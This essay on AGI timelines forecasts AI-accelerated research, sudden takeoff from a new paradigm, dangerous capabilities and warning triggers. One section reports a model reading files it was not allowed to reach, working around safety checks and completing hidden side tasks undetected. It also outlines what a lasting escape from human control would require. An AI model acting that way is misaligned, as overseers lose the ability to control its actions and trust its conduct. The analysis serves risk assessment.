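*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the figure of 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. Counting it brings AI's share below half. If these shares apply to the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast by METR's estimate, and less than 1.5 times as fast by Tadepalli's. Neither number can be used directly in the hazard formula, because METR measured improvements to LLMs and nobody has measured the search for what might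 replace them.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

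In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

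In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

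The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it appeared in a document for investors, who might be impressed by fast progress. That makes METR's separate estimate more useful. Both organisations put the speed-up near two, which matters much more than the exact date of the crossing, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the result for September. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first 26 percent. If people still choose which questions to study, the last part of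 the work to be automated could be the part that matters most for finding a new paradigm.

### Original ideas from AI

Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had resisted great effort. In November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it, a proof made with AI settled the hypothesis. The example still shows that people can miss an idea for a very long time, but it no longer gives any reason to expect such an idea to remain undiscovered once AI is used to look for it.

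In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify them. PyTorch and GitHub have never provided the main idea of a paper, so this result is hard to reconcile with the comparison to them.

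Individual successes do not show how much faster discovery has become overall. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, compares rates of public discovery before and after the start of 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some errors probably remain.

| Field | Change in 2026, as of August | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Sharp acceleration | Reported flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption program, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August |
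| Mathematics | Some acceleration, hard to measure | AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists |
| Faster algorithms | No clear acceleration | Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year |

The last row was out of date by November. One of the records in the note is the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, and followed in November with an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

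The models were much less impressive in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, also published in November, where they mostly reused existing ideas in research tasks. Both findings can be true because the tasks were different. The mathematical problems were stated precisely, and a correct answer was valuable however the model found it. In Epoch AI's research tasks, the models also had to work out what was worth noticing.

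### From proofs to learning methods

The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI improves fastest where it gets plenty of feedback on whether it is succeeding. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found after the first reasoning models may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

A new learning method is easier to check than a business strategy or a philosophical argument, because researchers can train a model with it and see how well the model does. But the result of a small training run is less conclusive than a proof checker's and can be misleading. The first version of a new paradigm may do worse than a well-tuned LLM, and an AI system rewarded for beating the current score would discard it. People could write better tests, such as measuring how much practice an AI needs to master an unfamiliar game, but choosing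 the right test already requires some idea of what LLMs lack.

Failed attempts also cost more. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch and Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. A failure rate of about 90 per cent is acceptable when an attempt consists only of writing, but it could be unaffordable if every attempt also required a large training run.

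The public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible is fairly close to this kind of research. According to the METR note, by August people had attributed only five of the improvements to AI, and these made up a fairly small share of the progress. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that such small results from so much AI effort meant "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, which is not outstanding for that contest.

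The best AI can probably do more than these contests show. Contestants may not always mention that AI helped them, and companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods secret. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps the public with developing frontier LLMs. But all the contest entries refine known methods, so even a long run of AI victories would be only indirect evidence that AI could invent a replacement for LLMs.

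Another reason for doubt, according to Wiblin, is that programming is only one part of AI research. As AI takes it over, employees spend more time on the rest. Some of that work is messy and takes a long time to show results, so AI could remain bad at it for many years after mastering code. But Wiblin also points out that AI agents became far more useful in late 2025 without visible progress on continual learning or world models, which many people had thought agents would need. An LLM might also become a good enough researcher without those abilities.

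### How much compute limits the search

Even an excellent AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) excludes this waiting time from its definition of labour speed-up. Under that definition, AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy with no AI but with technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings, writing and thinking. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

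By November Cotra thought the figure might be about ten. The reasoning is that if effective compute grows twice as fast as before while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithmic efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5–3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2–3 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration is real and due to AI. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for LLMs imply a little over 3 times.

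Efficiency gains in turn depend on both labour and compute for experiments. A common way to model this is:

speed of research = labour^a × experimental compute^(1 − a)

Labour and compute here are multiples of their old levels, and *a* is the weight on labour. If the two matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and making research 2 to 3 times as fast with the same chips requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12. All these numbers concern labour, and their effect on the search for a new paradigm depends heavily on *a*:

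| Weight on labour | Speed of research with 10 times the labour | Labour needed to triple the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 39 times |
| 0.5, used by Cotra | 3.2 times | 9 times |
| 0.55, used by Greenblatt and Tadepalli | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | 3.4 times |

On Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour would therefore roughly triple the speed, as in the hazard example, if AI were as helpful in finding a new paradigm as in improving LLMs.

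Byrnes's views imply a high weight on labour, because he expects researchers to develop the next paradigm with small models and very little compute. The need to run experiments would then hardly slow AI down, and its usefulness would depend on whether it could do the thinking. One reason for a lower weight, given by Forethought, is that ideas whose value grows with scale are hard to recognise in small experiments. Forethought estimates that if every experiment since 2017 had used only 10¹⁸ operations, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the transformer.

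Large experiments may also reduce the need for judgement. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers would almost certainly notice it. A company with enormous computing power could have AI test many mediocre ideas and look for big differences in performance. This would suit today's LLMs, which are much better at running experiments than at choosing them.

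The supply of chips might limit acceleration anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic has not shown that this is possible, since its compute has been growing throughout. The paper also describes a way around the limit, in which better AI earns more money to pay for more chips and data. This would take longer than improving software, because somebody has to build the chips. Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

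### Why an early discovery might also mean a fast takeoff

AI that can help find a new paradigm can also help develop it, and may be better at development. Finding the paradigm could require an odd idea that looks worse than LLMs at first. Once a version works, researchers have a score to improve, and today's AI is very good at improving scores. LLMs might therefore contribute little to the discovery, as Byrnes expects, but a lot to the development that follows.

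If AI multiplied the developers' labour by ten and compute mattered as much as labour, Byrnes's upper limit of two years from the first impressive version to superintelligence would shrink to less than eight months. If compute were no obstacle, the limit would shrink to about ten weeks. Greenblatt thinks early versions might need a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which would take about two years instead of six if research ran three times as fast.

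The speed-up might not stay constant either. Cotra warns, without mentioning a new paradigm, that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Genewein and colleagues describe this mathematically as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as AI improves. They expect limits to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, but say nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

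If AI discovered the next paradigm, it would probably do so inside a large company. Such companies have the strongest unreleased models and can run far more copies of them than an outside researcher can afford. They also have the chips to scale up whatever they find. The new paradigm would then skip the period of obscurity that Byrnes expects.

Forecasters should therefore estimate the date of a new paradigm and the speed of its development together. Suppose h₀ is 3 per cent and they think research is equally likely to run at the old pace or three times as fast. If somebody finds a new paradigm within five years, the probability that research is running at the faster pace rises from 50 to 72 per cent, because faster research makes an early discovery more likely. If ten years pass without a discovery, that probability falls to about 35 per cent, and they should expect slower development once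 a discovery comes.

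## Dangerous capabilities and the warning before them

AI weaker than AGI can still be harmful, because AI can acquire some dangerous abilities long before others. People who take comfort from a plateau overlook this. An online summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misaligned models as separate threats. Each threat can also be more or less severe.

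| Danger | Level of ability | AI in late 2026 | Needs a new paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attack a weakly defended network alone | Reached in tests | No |
| Cyberattack | Defeat well-defended networks | Unknown | Probably not |
| Biological weapons | Help a person with basic training make a known weapon | Reached, in Anthropic's judgement | No |
| Biological weapons | Replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Probably not reached | Uncertain |
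| AI research | Double the pace of progress | Roughly reached at Anthropic | No |
| AI research | Replace human researchers | Not reached | Disputed |
| Escape from human direction | Get around particular restrictions | Reached in isolated incidents | No |
| Escape from human direction | Keep going for months while people try to stop it | Not reached | Perhaps |

If LLMs stopped improving tomorrow, the lower level of each danger would still be there.

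### Cyberattack and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose LLM. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available. According to Section 1 of an online summary of Anthropic's test results, the company restricted the model because of its hacking ability, although its safety policy did not require this.

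Anthropic worried most about exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to do something its owner has not allowed, such as taking over the computer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing them a step-change. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

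Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

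Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone extrapolating that trend would have expected a model this good in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

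The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase may have come from people looking harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview and got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages here were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

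### How a steady trend can produce a sudden gain

The Mythos case shows that a dangerous ability can improve abruptly without a new paradigm. One reason is that an attack usually has to succeed at many steps in a row. In AISI's simulation, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. That is a 38 per cent improvement, but it raised the number of complete attacks from none to 3 in 10.

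If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p³². This is 3 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent, and 38 per cent when *p* is 97 per cent. Real attackers can often retry a step, which makes the rise less steep. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin makes the more general point that straight lines on graphs are compatible with huge jumps in practical impact. He was undecided about whether people had overstated Mythos' abilities.

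Seven months is far less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump, but it still left defenders with that much less time to fix their software. Outsiders also had out-of-date information. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true, but its staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. In early 2026, a RAND review by Sarma and colleagues likewise said that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity.

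The jump may or may not have been a single event. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so an ability can change noticeably even between versions of one model.

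Hacking is unusually well suited to LLMs because an exploit either works or doesn't, so this case is weaker evidence about abilities that depend on judgement or long experience. A dangerous ability also doesn't always lead to disaster. Epoch AI notes that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

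### Biological weapons

Biological risk is harder to measure because the work takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is based on the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. It gave employees with no laboratory experience a standard, harmless task and compared those who had an AI model with those who had only the internet.

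Studies of this kind have had mixed results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, found a smaller effect than many experts had predicted. Much of the difference could be because writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. The models in that trial are also now old.

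Many written tests also no longer reveal much about new models, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Recent gains have mostly been on difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses two thresholds. For the first, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For the second, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new tests of the second threshold, more trials with people and independent assessments. These would be valuable because Anthropic is otherwise judging its own product.

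In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the models AISI tested had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

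So the lower threshold needs no new paradigm, though the higher one might if expert judgement in biology depends on years of practical experience that an LLM cannot acquire. But an AI that works with a trained scientist doesn't need all of that experience itself, and LLMs have already produced original ideas in mathematics. A plateau below AGI therefore offers little reassurance about the higher threshold either.

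### Automated research and escape from human direction

Anthropic says it has met its threshold for faster AI research, but in September it still considered Mythos 5.1 well below the level of its own researchers and engineers. These judgements are compatible, because AI can double the speed of a research team without being able to replace anyone on it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to the company's thresholds for automated research and new weapons, so its older and newer judgements may not be directly comparable.

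Escaping human direction can range from breaking one rule to avoiding control for months, and LLMs already break individual rules. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Inside the company, the model worked around safety checks to finish the user's task in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI as low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made the company less certain.

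A lasting escape would require much more. The AI would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or steal them, and adapt as people tried to shut it down. Transformer reports fast progress in AISI's tests of self-replication, which cover part of this. Adapting to opponents over months is close to learning on the job, which today's LLMs may be unable to do. People who expect a plateau therefore have more reason to consider lasting escape distant than any other danger in the table, but it is also the danger most likely to arrive suddenly if Byrnes is right about the next paradigm.

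### What people would see on each route

If LLMs keep improving through scale, outsiders can follow their test scores, count new data centres and try each released model before the next one arrives. This warning is imperfect, since companies use their best models internally first. Relevant abilities might also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August report. But the Mythos case suggests that outsiders misjudge the timing by months, and people already knew which companies to watch.

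A cheap new paradigm might give almost none of these signs:

| Sign | Continued scaling | Cheap new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Years of data | None until the AI is good enough to take the tests |
| Data centres | Large and slow to build | About ten chips |
| Weaker models on sale | Several a year | Perhaps none |
| Papers and public code | Incomplete, because companies keep secrets | Probably the main sign, but easy to overlook |

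In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes warns that regulators might mistake the most dangerous research for safety work, because many researchers looking for a new paradigm sincerely describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust.

Most published lists of warning signs assume the first route or a similar one. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, mainly lists better reasoning, wider use of AI agents, larger models and more spending on data centres. It also includes unexpected breakthroughs, the only sign on the list that could reveal a cheap new paradigm early, though someone would still have to recognise the breakthrough.

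This route is hard to see because it costs so little, but that would also make it cheap to check. Suppose 10,000 papers a year propose new ways for AI to learn, and a quick review picks out 1 per cent for a full test. If each test used ten H100 chips for 23 days, as in the earlier estimate for Byrnes's AI, all 100 tests would need about 63 chips running for a year. A government institute could easily afford that. Choosing the right 100 papers would be difficult, because an important one may look minor at first.

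The tests would also have to measure how quickly a system learns because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that keeps learning might fail a test today and work out the answer later. A small model that mastered unfamiliar tasks from about as many examples as a person needs would be a strong warning, even if it knew very little.

A public warning could also do harm if it revealed how the new AI works. Byrnes expects that takeoff would then be even faster, because more people could build it. But if the developers keep how the AI works secret, outsiders can't assess the danger or prepare for it. Confidential reporting to a government institute might avoid some of this problem, but only if the developers realised what they had and chose to report it.

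### Rules based on compute

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This is a reasonable way to identify the most capable LLMs without burdening every small developer, but it works much less well if the next paradigm needs far less compute to reach the same capabilities.

A rule that covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations, half of what GPT-4 used, would miss human-level AI if Byrnes's estimate of about 2 × 10²² is right, because that is 500 times below the limit. The commenter who thought his estimate was 15 times too low still gave a figure 33 times below the limit. Lowering the limit to 10²² would cover the AI Byrnes describes, but also anyone who used ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train superintelligence once the method is known, and that governments would gain only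 a little from knowing where all the giant data centres are.

Such rules would work better if Greenblatt is right. He expects a less efficient early version, which could use about as much compute as GPT-4 did, enough for the rule to apply. Regulators would then have some warning, though later versions that needed less compute would fall below the limit. Data-centre inspections and restrictions on buying advanced chips have the same weakness.

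Rules based on ability don't have this gap. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model has demonstrated, and that models should be tested before release, because one that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists. But a model can't be tested unless somebody knows about it, so such rules work well for a few large companies and poorly for an unknown group with ten chips.

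### Would RAND's triggers fire in time?

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments prepare plans for AGI arriving soon and choose observable events that would make them reconsider their assumptions. Their two examples are AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

If LLMs keep improving, both triggers could be met soon. METR's 27-hour time horizon would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. Some people might say that AI already met the first trigger when it translated Bun's 500,000 lines of code. The second depends on companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research, and "leads" may not mean the same as "substantially automates". Sarma and colleagues anticipate this kind of dispute and caution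 against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy.

A sudden breakthrough would be a harder test. The time a trigger leaves for safety measures to take effect is:

usable warning = time from trigger to danger − time to notice − time to act

Suppose outsiders take three months to notice that a new paradigm has set off a trigger. The table compares a government that then needs a year to act with one that has prepared well enough to act in a month. "Danger" here means superintelligence.

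| Time from trigger to danger | Usable warning if acting takes a year | If it takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, within Greenblatt's range | 21 months | 32 months |
| 2 years, Byrnes's upper limit | 9 months | 20 months |
| 8 months, that limit with ten times the labour | 7 months too late | 4 months |
| 1 week, close to Byrnes's lower limit | About 15 months too late | About 4 months too late |

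Preparation makes the triggers useful in the third case but not in the last. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the new AI sets off a trigger as soon as it becomes impressive. If it is first impressive at robotics or learning a language, it will not set off either trigger. LLMs may also have set off both triggers before the breakthrough, in which case neither could warn of the new paradigm.

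Sarma and colleagues partly allow for this. They recommend frequent monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extrapolate trends, and warn that the usual relationship between compute and performance may not hold if architectures or training methods change. They also favour investments that would be useful under any paradigm, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test new systems. Byrnes goes further and argues that work on controlling the next kind of AI, including ways to test it safely, has to start while that AI still seems irrelevant. For the fastest cases in the table, safeguards would have to be in place before a trigger fired.

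## Combining the views in one forecast

A government deciding what to prepare before any trigger fires needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive soon and how likely it is to arrive suddenly. People who are sure that LLMs will become AGI can use a forecast of LLM progress, and people who agree with Byrnes can use a forecast for new paradigms. Anyone unsure which view is right can use a mixture forecast, which averages the two forecasts, weighting each by the chance that its view is right.

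Let *p* be the chance that current methods are enough for AGI. If they are, F₁(t) is the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years. If AGI needs a new paradigm, that chance is F₂(t). The mixture forecast is:

P(AGI within t years) = p × F₁(t) + (1 − p) × F₂(t)

Either current methods are enough or they aren't, so the formula follows from the basic rules of probability. The forecaster has to decide what counts as a current method. If continual learning counts, *p* goes up, but F₁ must then include the time needed to develop it.

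Each route also needs a chance that takeoff is sudden. If these chances are s₁ and s₂:

P(sudden arrival within t years) = p × F₁(t) × s₁ + (1 − p) × F₂(t) × s₂

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An arrival counts as sudden if superintelligence follows AGI within a year.

Suppose AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving within five years and a 90 per cent chance within ten if current methods are enough. That is roughly a constant 21 per cent chance each year. If AGI needs a new paradigm, suppose the wait for its discovery follows Alexander's rule for the nine-year-old transformer, and development then takes one year. The chance of AGI is then 1 − 9/(9 + 4), or 31 per cent, within five years and 1 − 9/(9 + 9), or 50 per cent, within ten. Finally, suppose takeoff has a 20 per cent chance of being sudden if it comes from LLMs and 50 per cent if it comes from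 a new paradigm. The second figure is higher because Byrnes may be right that little work would remain after the discovery.

| Chance that current methods are enough | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years | Sudden arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 39% | 58% | 23.6% |
| 0% | 31% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who lowers *p* from 50 to 20 per cent has become much more confident of a plateau. On these numbers, their chance of AGI within ten years falls from 70 to 58 per cent, because their chance of a gradual arrival falls from 48.5 to 34.4 per cent. Their chance of a sudden arrival rises slightly, from 21.5 to 23.6 per cent.

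### When a plateau is reassuring

This result depends on how likely each kind of AGI is to take off suddenly. Over ten years, AGI is 1.8 times as likely to arrive if current methods are enough as if they aren't. Believing in a plateau therefore lowers the forecast chance of a sudden arrival, unless a new paradigm is more than 1.8 times as likely as LLMs to take off suddenly. Over five years, the threshold is 2.3.

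| Sudden takeoff from LLMs | Sudden takeoff from a new paradigm | Sudden arrival within 10 years, p = 50% | Same, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 21.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| 30% | 50% | 26% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 29% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% | 11.6% |

So a plateau is good news for someone who thinks both routes are equally likely to end in a sudden takeoff, and for someone who expects LLMs to automate AI research and then improve very fast. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has modelled that process of automation and improvement in detail. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's Eli Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI that can do all of a company's coding, and a 60 per cent chance that it arrives within three years.

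Lifland measures from a point before AGI, so his figures don't fit the example exactly. But if "sudden" meant three years and the chance of a sudden takeoff from LLMs were 60 per cent, even a new paradigm that was certain to take off suddenly could not make up for its later arrival. Byrnes, who puts almost all his probability on a fast climb from a new paradigm and very little on LLMs, would reach the opposite conclusion. The argument that a plateau brings no safety therefore depends on how strong the case is that a sudden takeoff is much more likely from a new paradigm than from LLMs.

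### Common mistakes with dates

For a forecaster who is 80 per cent sure of a plateau, the median of the mixture in the example is about seven and a half years. Using only the forecast for a new paradigm would ignore the less likely route and make AGI seem further away than the forecaster's own beliefs imply. The median would rise to ten years, and the chance of AGI within five years would fall from 39 to 31 per cent.

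The two views can be combined by averaging their probabilities that AGI will have arrived by a given date, but averaging their median waits gives the wrong median. The median wait is about 2.9 years if current methods are enough and ten years if they aren't, and the average of the two is 6.4 years. With *p* at 50 per cent, the chance that AGI has arrived by then is already 58 per cent, so the combined median is earlier. Averaging the mean waits is worse, because Alexander's rule gives so much probability to very long waits that its mean is infinite.

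Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar mistake with benchmark scores. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. They were too low because the faster trend continued, but they would have been too high if progress had returned to the old trend. A forecast with one peak for each trend would have described his uncertainty better.

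Another mistake is to treat the routes to AGI as independent, because the 90 per cent chance for LLMs applies only if current methods are enough, which is uncertain. Multiplying the routes' chances of failure over ten years gives 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which would make AGI 95 per cent likely. With *p* at 50 per cent, the correct figure is 70 per cent. It would be 72.5 per cent if F₁ did not already include the chance that a new paradigm produces AGI even though current methods are enough.

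The example also leaves out some connections between the routes. Better LLMs could speed up the search for their replacement, while a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan could slow both routes. A forecaster who expects either should change F₁ and F₂ together.

### If five years pass without AGI

Time without AGI is evidence that current methods aren't enough, because AGI would probably have arrived if they were. The updated chance is:

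p′ = p(1 − F₁) / [p(1 − F₁) + (1 − p)(1 − F₂)]

If *p* starts at 0.5, then after five years the numerator of this fraction is 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15, and the other term in the denominator is 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.35. So *p* falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

The chance of AGI in the following five years is then 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the first five. Without updating *p*, the estimate would be 47 per cent. The chance of a sudden arrival falls only from 14.7 to 13.7 per cent, because new paradigms account for more of the remaining probability.

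A more confident forecast for LLMs would lose more credibility if it failed. If the chance of AGI within five years had been 90 per cent instead of 70, *p* would fall to 0.13. People who confidently predict AGI from LLMs by 2028 should therefore be ready to change their minds quickly if it doesn't come.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed a deadline of this kind, suggesting that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like mid-2025. Valentine predicts that by then they will have moved their dates back a little while still insisting that AGI is just around the corner.

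This would be much stronger evidence than the mere absence of AGI. Suppose the chance of 2028 looking like 2025 is 10 per cent if current methods are enough and 50 per cent if they aren't. Seeing it happen would then lower *p* from 0.50 to 0.17. People would have good reason to stop expecting AGI from LLMs, but not to stop worrying about AGI, because the example would still give a 39 per cent chance of AGI in the five years after 2028 and a 16 per cent chance of a sudden arrival. Late 2026 already looks very different from mid-2025, so Valentine's condition will probably not be met.

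### "This decade or bust"

Dwarkesh Patel has summed up another argument about waiting as "this decade or bust". AI has improved largely because developers have multiplied their compute every year. They can't keep doing that for much longer, so if AGI doesn't arrive soon, the chance of it arriving in any given year should drop.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Todd updated in October 2026, attributes the limits to chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already uses about half of its most advanced capacity. Once AI uses all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories depend on machines from a single company, ASML, which may be able to support only 20 per cent growth a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30 per cent a year, AI compute would grow by about 50 per cent a year, compared with three-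 to fivefold a year recently.

Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it could take five to seven. These figures correspond roughly to cutting the hazard rate for AGI to a half or a third. The table applies such cuts to the worked example after five years without AGI:

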